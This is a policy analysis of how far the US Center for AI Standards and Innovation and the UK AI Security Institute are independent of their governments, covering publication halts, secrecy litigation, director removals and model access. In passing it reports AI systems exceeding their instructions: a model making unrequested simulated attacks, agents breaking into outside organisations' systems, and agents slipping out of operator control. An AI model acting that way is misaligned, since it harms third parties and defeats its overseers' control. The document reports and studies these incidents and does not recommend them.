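For now, the order defines "superintelligence" by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That covers a spam filter as well as GPT-6 Astra, whereas researchers use the word for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. But Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, so the proposal is due in late November. If the new definition covers only the most powerful systems, the centre's remit could shrink without anyone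 editing the six duties. Most of the software that a welfare office or police force uses would then no longer be covered.

### Is the President entitled to set the agenda?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy and supports the centre, welcomed the 2025 change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and said the remaining challenge was to give the centre enough resources and authority. The group also pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI began during Trump's first term.

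There is a good democratic argument for this view. The centre spends public money, and if its scientists chose their own political targets, voters could not correct them, whereas voters can remove a president who directs the centre to the wrong problem. Having the centre evaluate Chinese models was also reasonable, since the DeepSeek results showed real dangers to American users. The centre can raise problems with American developers privately under its voluntary agreements, but for a Chinese model, a public warning is probably its best tool.

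Carvao drew the opposite conclusion a month after the renaming. He argued that it marked a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's list of duties supports him on the change of emphasis, and also shows how one-sided its attention has become. Its staff look for covert behaviour in Chinese models, for agreement with official Chinese claims, and for the spread of Chinese AI among American users. A monitor of power concentration would ask the same questions about domestic AI, which the centre has not been instructed to do.

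The centre's duties do not forbid testing American models for hidden loyalties, and there is no public record of staff proposing such a test and Lutnick refusing. The centre may simply have been busy with other things. But the lack of a prohibition may make little practical difference, because the people who would have to approve the test are the ones it might embarrass. Voters can hold the president to account, which can justify presidential control of a testing laboratory. That justification fails for a monitor meant to detect a president using AI to escape accountability, and presidential control can make such a monitor useless.

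CAISI's mandate does not cover the government's own conduct at all. It covers companies somewhat better, because CAISI's duties include the capabilities of American systems, and a large gap between the systems a developer keeps private and those it sells could count as a national security concern. Those duties do not extend to who controls the systems inside the company. UK AISI's remit comes closer to that question.

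The centre may soon get new tasks. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which overlap heavily with the centre's.

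## Who decides what the institutes may publish?

The White House decides what the American institute may publish, if the press reports of 2026 are right. The British institute publishes much more, including unflattering results about American companies' models. However, its staff work under strict confidentiality agreements, and some of their findings reach the public in documents that the companies write.

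### The announcement that disappeared

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give government scientists new models before release, to test for security flaws. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, and that its link led first to an error message and later to the home page of CAISI, as the US centre was then called. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

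Reuters confirmed the removal by checking the site itself, but the explanation for it comes from unnamed people. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security. If this account is right, the centre needed White House approval even for a positive announcement that contained no test results and embarrassed nobody.

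### The June halt and the July reports

Trump signed the order on 2 June, giving security agencies the lead in judging which models have dangerous hacking skills. The Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that the following week National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The White House spokeswoman quoted in the article praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

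The same sources described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and some complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was among the companies that urged the administration to preserve the centre's power.

The centre then published two assessments in July. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and released the result on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on Kimi K3 six days later.

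Officials may have lifted the halt within weeks or made an exception for Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration was happy to publicize. The dates fit an exception somewhat better. The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, and the new framework for reviewing models is dated 31 July, so both reports came out during the supposed pause. No further reports seem to have been published in the nearly four months after it.

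The evidence for that later silence is decent but imperfect. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the centre's latest news, and its general list of AI news included no model assessment newer than Kimi K3's. But each list omits one of the two July reports, so neither is complete.

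The length of the gap proves little, because the centre has never published on a fixed schedule. Its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 140 days apart, and by 24 November only 124 days had passed since its Kimi K3 report. The centre had also lost staff. According to AP, its last permanent director resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was filling in. These losses might have reduced its output without anyone ordering it to publish less.

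### What continued

Testing continued, according to the Journal's sources in June. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported the same in July, citing two people familiar with the centre's role. It adds that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before the government forced the model offline, and that the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The public cannot judge whether the results should have had more influence, because the centre has not published an assessment of that model.

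CAISI still published some results for American models, as comparisons for Chinese ones. A few weeks after the reported halt, its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 included new scores on a set of difficult hacking challenges: 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 65.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 39.3% for GLM-5.2. Staff had tested the American models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off.

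The centre also continued to issue guidance, so AP's phrase about research is a little too broad. In October it and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents might slip out of control. The tenth is to share information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that their operator did not instruct. This excludes cases where an agent carries out its operator's unlawful order exactly, the kind a monitor of power concentration would care about most.

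AP reports that Congress started asking in August why the centre's assessments had stopped. AP does not name the members who asked or report any reply, and in November the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre. Congress would have had trouble pointing to a broken rule, because the centre's listed duties include leading unclassified evaluations but none requires it to publish the results.

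AP also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House could alter or mute findings, while others thought that closeness to the President might bring the centre more money and prominence. Both could happen, and a monitor that gained funding this way would be getting it from the people it was supposed to watch.

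### The Protect Democracy case

A lawsuit over the White House's new framework has produced better evidence, because the government had to give its reasons for secrecy in writing. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes the consolidation of power in the presidency, asked for the framework in August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration had finished a "voluntary" system for reviewing models before release, but had not disclosed what it contained, which companies took part or what law permitted it. On 1 September, the group sued four agencies in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

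The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which may refuse under certain exemptions. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the AI testing framework, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of "trusted partners", and the legal authority for it all. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

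An agency that withholds records in such a case lists them with its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal, presidential or legal advice |
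| Draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority | 7 | Privilege only |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The earliest of the 28 messages predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were apparently telling developers which partners could have a model before its release while the rules were still unfinished. A monitor would want those messages because they record who received the most capable technology first and on whose authority. The government responds that it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted for national security purposes.

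The draft order is the most revealing item, because the government did not claim that releasing it would endanger security. It withheld, as privileged advice, its only record on the framework's legal basis. Administrations of both parties protect drafts and lawyers' advice, and with good reason, since officials would otherwise stop asking candid questions. But the public cannot see the legal basis for a system that affects which products companies can sell.

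Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. The case also concerns the White House's rules for testing, and none of the listed records is a test result from the centre. The Commerce Department unit named in the refusal is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is separate from NIST.

### Britain: ministers, companies and confidentiality

UK AISI kept publishing through the same months. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had made simulated attacks that nobody had requested, which was unwelcome publicity for OpenAI. The institute is part of a government department and its staff act on a minister's authority, so the technology secretary could presumably stop a report, whatever the usual sign-off process.

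Companies also influence what the public learns through non-disclosure agreements. A Bloomberg opinion column in Mint reports that strict agreements bind the institute's workers, who still talk in private about their worries over new AI systems, and that many of them want the government to intervene more. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, publicly warned about self-improving AI after leaving Anthropic. A company that lends out an unreleased model needs to know that its secrets are safe, and without the agreements the institute would probably see less. But an employee who thinks a published report understates a danger may be unable to say so. To monitor concentration of power, an institute would need narrower agreements that protect technical secrets but let staff report on how a company or ministry uses a system.

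Some findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI is better at the work. That may be right, but companies choose what their cards include.

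Publishing through the developer makes sense for weaknesses in safeguards, because the company has to learn of a weakness before criminals do and can then report it in its card together with the repair. It would work badly for findings about power. If the institute learned that an executive was reserving an unreleased model for a few allies, the executive's company would have no reason to publish the finding, and readers of the card could not tell that anything was missing.

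### Would the case for secrecy cover a report on the state?

The government has a good argument for keeping some cyber findings secret. An evaluation that explains how a model broke into a network can show others how to do the same. The June order classifies the government's test for dangerous cyber skills. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but explains that this secrecy has some merit, because adversaries who knew the test could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. In its October letter, the National Cyber Director's office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Foreign spies could presumably also use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for the model.

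But the centre has already published findings while withholding the dangerous details. For the GLM-5.2 report, its staff wrote 30 malicious requests covering sabotage and similar activities, and published how often the model complied but not the requests themselves. They also published the scores from their hijacking tests while keeping the tests private.

The two institutes went further with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes their conclusion that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once given network access. It also helped with such attacks without refusing. A criminal choosing a model to download could use these findings, but both governments evidently thought the warning was worth that risk.

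Most of what a monitor would publish about a government carries much less risk. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the share of police tasks done without an officer who could refuse. The argument for secrecy is stronger for autonomous weapons and intelligence work, where even a total might reveal something. In those areas, the monitor could publish its overall judgement and give the details to legislators with security clearance. The June order does not provide for this in its own tests. Hickok points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on Congress's behalf.

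One American project comes close to this subject. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement (NIST lists it among its news). A natural next step would be to publish a summary of which models agencies use and for which decisions, since this information would rarely need to be secret.

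However, officials have claimed more secrecy than the security argument supports. Asked about the framework, a White House spokesperson said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*). A finding about the government's own use of AI could go unpublished even if releasing it would not harm security. If the centre's staff wrote it as advice to the White House office they now reportedly answer to, officials could try to withhold it under the same privilege they claimed for the draft order.

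The US centre fails the test of freedom to publish. Even if officials lifted the June halt after a few weeks, the centre could publish again only because they allowed it. The reported instruction concerned assessments of companies' products, where the government had little to hide about itself. A report on the President's own use of AI would be much harder to publish.

UK AISI does considerably better on companies, because it publishes critical results under its own name, although non-disclosure agreements limit what its staff can add. We can infer little from this about how it would handle an adverse finding about its own government. A British minister loses little when the institute embarrasses OpenAI, but a report that the Home Office had automated the jobs of officials who could refuse an order would embarrass the minister's own colleagues. The institute's criminal misuse team also works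 with the Home Office. A written rule giving the institute's director the final decision on publication would help, but only while ministers kept it in place.

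## What protects the institutes from their own governments?

The institutes have almost no legal protection from their own governments. In April 2026 the White House removed a director of the US centre four days into the job, and in July a new British prime minister moved UK AISI to another department by announcement. Both institutes have some informal protection, because companies and legislators find them useful and their staff could easily get better-paid work elsewhere. This has kept testing going in both countries so far, but it would probably protect an institute much less if it published an adverse finding.

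### Existence, independence and power

A campaigner who wants an institute on a statutory footing may be asking for any of three things:

- Existence. An act of the legislature establishes the body, so ministers cannot close it without changing the law.
- Independence. The law restricts who may appoint and dismiss the head, and who may cut the budget.
- Power. The law lets the body demand documents, models or testimony, with a penalty for anyone who refuses.

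South Korean law provides for an AI safety institute but gives it little protection from the government. The government opened the institute in November 2024 inside a state research laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so a minister who stopped operating it would apparently break no law. The article also lists the institute's tasks, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate AI. The Act does not protect the institute's head from dismissal, and it gives the minister, not the institute, the power to demand documents from AI companies. It also exempts AI used only for national defence or security, which a monitor would have most reason to examine.

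The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has a founding statute and strong powers over companies. But since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the President has been able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

Independence matters most for a monitor of power concentration. Such a monitor could work for some time from public records and voluntary cooperation, but an adverse finding would immediately put it in conflict with the people who can dismiss its head.

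### Britain: half a sentence in a fact sheet

UK AISI has none of the three. It is a unit of a government department, and no statute mentions it. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would turn it into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister in his department, replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but did not say whether the institute would get those powers.

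Clark's principle makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a medical regulator understands better than a model tester would. But it leaves open who checks a model before anyone uses it, and many government uses of AI have no sector regulator.

A public petition had already gone further, calling for legal authority to evaluate models before their release in Britain and block dangerous ones, and for institute teams inside the regulators. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) shows 15 signatures soon after the petition opened in May 2025 and projects a final total of 84, far below the 10,000 at which the government normally responds. The petitioners argued that legal powers would protect the institute's impartiality and longevity. They were probably right about longevity, but impartiality depends more on who appoints and dismisses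 the director, which the petition did not mention. Ministers would also have a stronger reason to want a friendly director if the institute could block products.

The question came up again in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Mondaq (2026) describes amendments that members of the House of Lords proposed to a cyber security bill. These would let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. The government rejected the idea, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off". The amendments are now unlikely to pass.

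The power to switch off AI systems in an emergency would belong to a minister. It would be a check on a company that had lost control of its systems or was using them to gather power. But it would also let the government switch off systems that its critics or rivals depend on, and an institute it controls could hardly certify that the emergency was real.

In September, Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law. This one defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent "relevant human authorities". An AI system that helped those authorities escape everyone else's control would not meet this definition.

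Meanwhile, the institute got a new sponsor. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished Kyle's old department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on his first day, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, covers the institute in half a sentence. Responsibility for it moved, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

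This combination is awkward for a monitor. The Cabinet Office now leads AI adoption across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce beside the Prime Minister is supposed to find opportunities for "public sector transformation". If UK AISI reported that this programme was removing officials who could refuse an improper order, it would be criticising one of its own department's main projects. The move could improve the institute's access to information, though, because the Cabinet Office is better placed than most departments to know which ministries use AI and for what.

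Personal ties also continue, because Jade Leung still helps to lead the institute and advises the centre of government on AI. At the end of September she gave up her full-time work for both the Prime Minister and the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

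Some evidence suggests the institute is independent in practice. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Few heads of government units criticise a prime minister's first decisions in the press. But Hogarth was defending his staff, which is much safer than accusing the government of misusing AI.

### Four days, three months, and an acting director

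The US centre is part of NIST, an agency with its own statute, but no statute covers the centre or its duties. The Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but that description fits neither its legal position nor its recent history.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

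A director's former employer is a reasonable concern, since the director would be judging that company's models against its competitors'. Hogarth had a similar problem in Britain because he was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, he sold his shares after joining the institute. The White House could have kept Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models. Removing him altogether looks more like a judgement about the company than a precaution against bias, though no official has publicly explained why it was done.

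Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over later in April and resigned in July. The evidence of political pressure is much weaker in his case. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, but *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's explanation that the post had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found no permanent director in place in November.

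An interim head has less standing than a permanent one to refuse an instruction, because the people giving the instruction also choose the successor. This applies in Britain too, where Adam Beaumont was still interim director of UK AISI in May 2026. But no British minister is known to have removed a director of the institute.

### The line to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and to Cairncross, who reportedly helped to halt the centre's publications in June. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, in roughly the same month that Burns arrived and left.

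The informal line to a White House office, which the Associated Press reported in November, sounds looser than a formal transfer, but the two accounts may describe stages of the same plan. An informal line is worse for people outside the government, because they cannot tell whose approval a finding needed. A transfer produces a signed, dated order that a congressional committee can ask to see.

A White House official defended the move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and the complaint has some basis. When the White House first responded to Mythos in the spring, Politico named seven officials who were weighing in, and none of them worked at the centre. Fall joined the technical meetings the following Monday. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, its programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and the list of participants included the Commerce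 Department but not the centre. The White House may hear from scientists earlier if they report directly to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The White House's willingness to listen does not, however, free the centre to contradict it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation.

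### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals would write the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act has moved furthest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June, the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

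The bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, with more stability and a little more money. Transformer explains that a House rule stops bills from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for the centre. Some members wanted more, but the rule blocked their amendments. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs further powers.

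The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. According to FedScoop, it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire outside auditors licensed by the centre. The companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Four senators introduced their own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February, according to MeriTalk.

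| Bill | Existence | Independence | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yes | Study of a move out of NIST | Study of further powers | Passed committee on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes | Moves out of NIST, stays in the Commerce Department | Licenses auditors of large developers | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes | No known change | New standards work, no known power to compel | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |

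None of them is likely to pass soon. Transformer judged in July that the Great American AI Act had almost no chance in this Congress, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* notes that by November Congress was in its final session before Democrats take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced, though the unanimous committee vote suggests that somebody will do so.

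Transformer argues that writing the centre into law would help insulate it from politics and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is convincing, but the first is doubtful, because an administration can leave a statutory agency without a confirmed director and withhold its reports. Congress established the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the subject of the CyberScoop article, by statute in 2018. CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director at any point in Trump's second term, and in late October Senator Ron Wyden was still waiting for it to release a public version of a report on telephone network security.

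Wyden was at least able to place a hold on Trump's first nominee to lead CISA until the report came out, and that nominee eventually withdrew. Senators cannot do the same with the centre, because its director does not need their confirmation. Requiring confirmation would be a small change, and it might help a monitor more than the extra $5 million or $10 million.

Putting the centre's present duties into law also has a drawback. A future commerce secretary could add the government's own use of AI to Lutnick's list by press release. If Congress fixed the duties by statute without that item, a reluctant administration could say the law did not allow the work.

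### What *Trump v. Slaughter* rules out

The obvious remedy for what happened to Burns is a law letting the President dismiss the director only for misconduct, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule, which Congress had written for the FTC in 1914.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three.

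In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs others to help him carry out the laws. He can answer for what they do only if he can remove them. In the Court's view, this power of removal keeps officials accountable to the President and the President accountable to the people. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the President's power to remove FTC commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts added that agencies independent of the President do not become neutral experts, and often just become more subservient to Congress.

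This argument has some force when applied to regulators, because their decisions bind people who never voted for them. It applies poorly to a monitor of the executive, which binds nobody and would be better if it were more responsive to Congress.

The ruling did not change the centre's position, because its director never had any protection from dismissal, but it does limit reform. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) lists agencies whose protections are now in doubt, among them the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the commissioners who license nuclear reactors can lose their protection, a new AI regulator inside the executive branch is very unlikely to get any. The ruling may also affect the centre's scientists, who are federal employees. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA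 Journal that the wording could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents still protect civil servants.

The Court left two exceptions. One is for the Federal Reserve, because of its particular history. The other is for bodies that exercise no executive power, a category whose limits the Court declined to define. It pointed to *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which it decided that members of the Federal Election Commission whom Congress had helped to choose could investigate and inform, as a monitor does, but could not enforce the law.

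Congress could probably protect a body that only gathers and publishes evidence, particularly one outside the departments that answer to the President. This is untested, and a government lawyer would argue that testing models for the Commerce Department is executive work. The protection would be much harder to defend if the body could license auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposes, or punish companies. In the United States, giving a monitor more power over companies is therefore likely to make it less independent of the President. A monitor should choose independence and rely on congressional committees' power to demand documents.

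Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. Parliament could quickly give UK AISI's director a protected term, much as it protects the head of the National Audit Office. But a government with a firm majority could repeal that protection nearly as quickly.

### Reconciling the budgets

Published figures for the two institutes' budgets seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different periods and sources of money.

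| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | UK AISI, June 2026 | One year |
| £360 million (about $480 million) | The Indian Express, May 2026 | Total government backing, apparently over several years |
| $10 million | Associated Press, November 2026 | The US centre's yearly allocation |
| About $15 million | Transformer, July 2026 | The $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan |

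At the exchange rate in The Indian Express, £66 million is about $88 million. That is nearly nine times $10 million, which is close to the Associated Press's statement that the US centre gets about one-eighth of the British budget, and nearly six times $15 million, which matches Transformer's comparison. The American figures therefore differ only over whether to count the loan. The £360 million would last more than five years at the current rate of spending, so it cannot be an annual budget comparable to the American $10 million.

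How an institute gets its money matters as much as the amount. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the executive branch manages to improve federal computer systems, so the President's officials control about a third of the centre's money this year. In Britain, Parliament votes on a department's budget as a whole, and ministers decide how much of it the institute receives. They have been generous, with a further £120 million in October 2026, but they could cut the institute's share without a separate vote. South Korea's Act permits the state to fund its institute but sets no minimum.

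### Who would object?

Neither institute is independent of the people it would have to monitor. Those people can dismiss its head, cut its budget and, in Britain and the United States, close it without legislation. UK AISI has been treated better, but only because successive ministers chose to do so.

Those ministers hold back because a visible attack on the institute would cause them trouble. UK AISI was the only non-American government body that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a position no government would lightly give up. Its staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far larger sums from AI companies, so they probably fear dismissal less than most officials do. The US centre also has defenders, including OpenAI and some members of Congress.

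These allies want a competent tester of models. OpenAI also sells its models to governments, and it would gain little by defending a centre that reported on how federal agencies use them. The members of Congress, at least those in the opposition party, would be more reliable. In January the opposition takes control of the committees that can summon Raman and ask whom his staff report to.

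## What can the institutes see, and who can cut off their access?

Even a director whom ministers could not dismiss could report only on what the institute can see. Both institutes see unreleased models because companies choose to give them access, and that access can easily stop. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving it to UK AISI first, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back others until American officials had reviewed them. A monitor of power concentration would also need information that companies don't give testers, such as who inside a company uses its best model and what the company has built for the armed forces.

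### How a company lends a model

In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, these gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on the models' capabilities and risks. The American and British institutes already had a memorandum with each other that allowed them to share access to models, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with the US centre in May 2026, but officials took down the announcement within a week.

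UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact and frequent technical meetings during critical phases. Anthropic found that long collaboration revealed more complex weaknesses than single tests did, because the testers got to know the system.

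The terms on which a company lends a model affect what testers can conclude. An early version may behave differently from the one the company sells, and tests of a version with its safeguards on may miss skills that a criminal could unlock. Time and computing power also matter. UK AISI found that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the usual cap on computing, and that the field then seems to advance faster. A company that lent a model for two days with a small computing allowance would probably get a more reassuring result than one that lent it for a month.

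Companies are the first to see results about weaknesses in their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times (reprinted in The Indian Express) that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The institute's researchers share much of their other work only with certain government agencies and companies, and they don't learn how developers train the leading models.

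This exchange has worked without a law requiring it because companies benefit from the free criticism. They are unlikely to volunteer evidence against their own executives, either in this exchange or in the system cards they write.

### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the institute published its findings six days after the company announced the model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was also using the model while CISA, which defends American civilian networks, did not have it. UK AISI therefore apparently had better access than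 CISA for a while.

On 12 June Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes the order as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid breaking the order. As worded, the order also applied to UK AISI's British staff, although a minister told the House of Lords four days later that the institute had worked with both models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

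Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the decision as part of a pattern of flip-flopping. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, his letter reportedly records that Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. OpenAI had also staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

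The restrictions worried officials abroad. In July the Commons science committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). A South Korean official told MLex the same month that the leading national safety institutes were uneasy about Washington's influence over releases. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks to Britain of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by Minval Politika (*Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*).

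Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to vetted American organisations. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody confirmed it and Anthropic gave no reason. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after long negotiations, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

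The clearest official account is a letter from the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and trade committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him on the "trusted relationships" that made such tests possible. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

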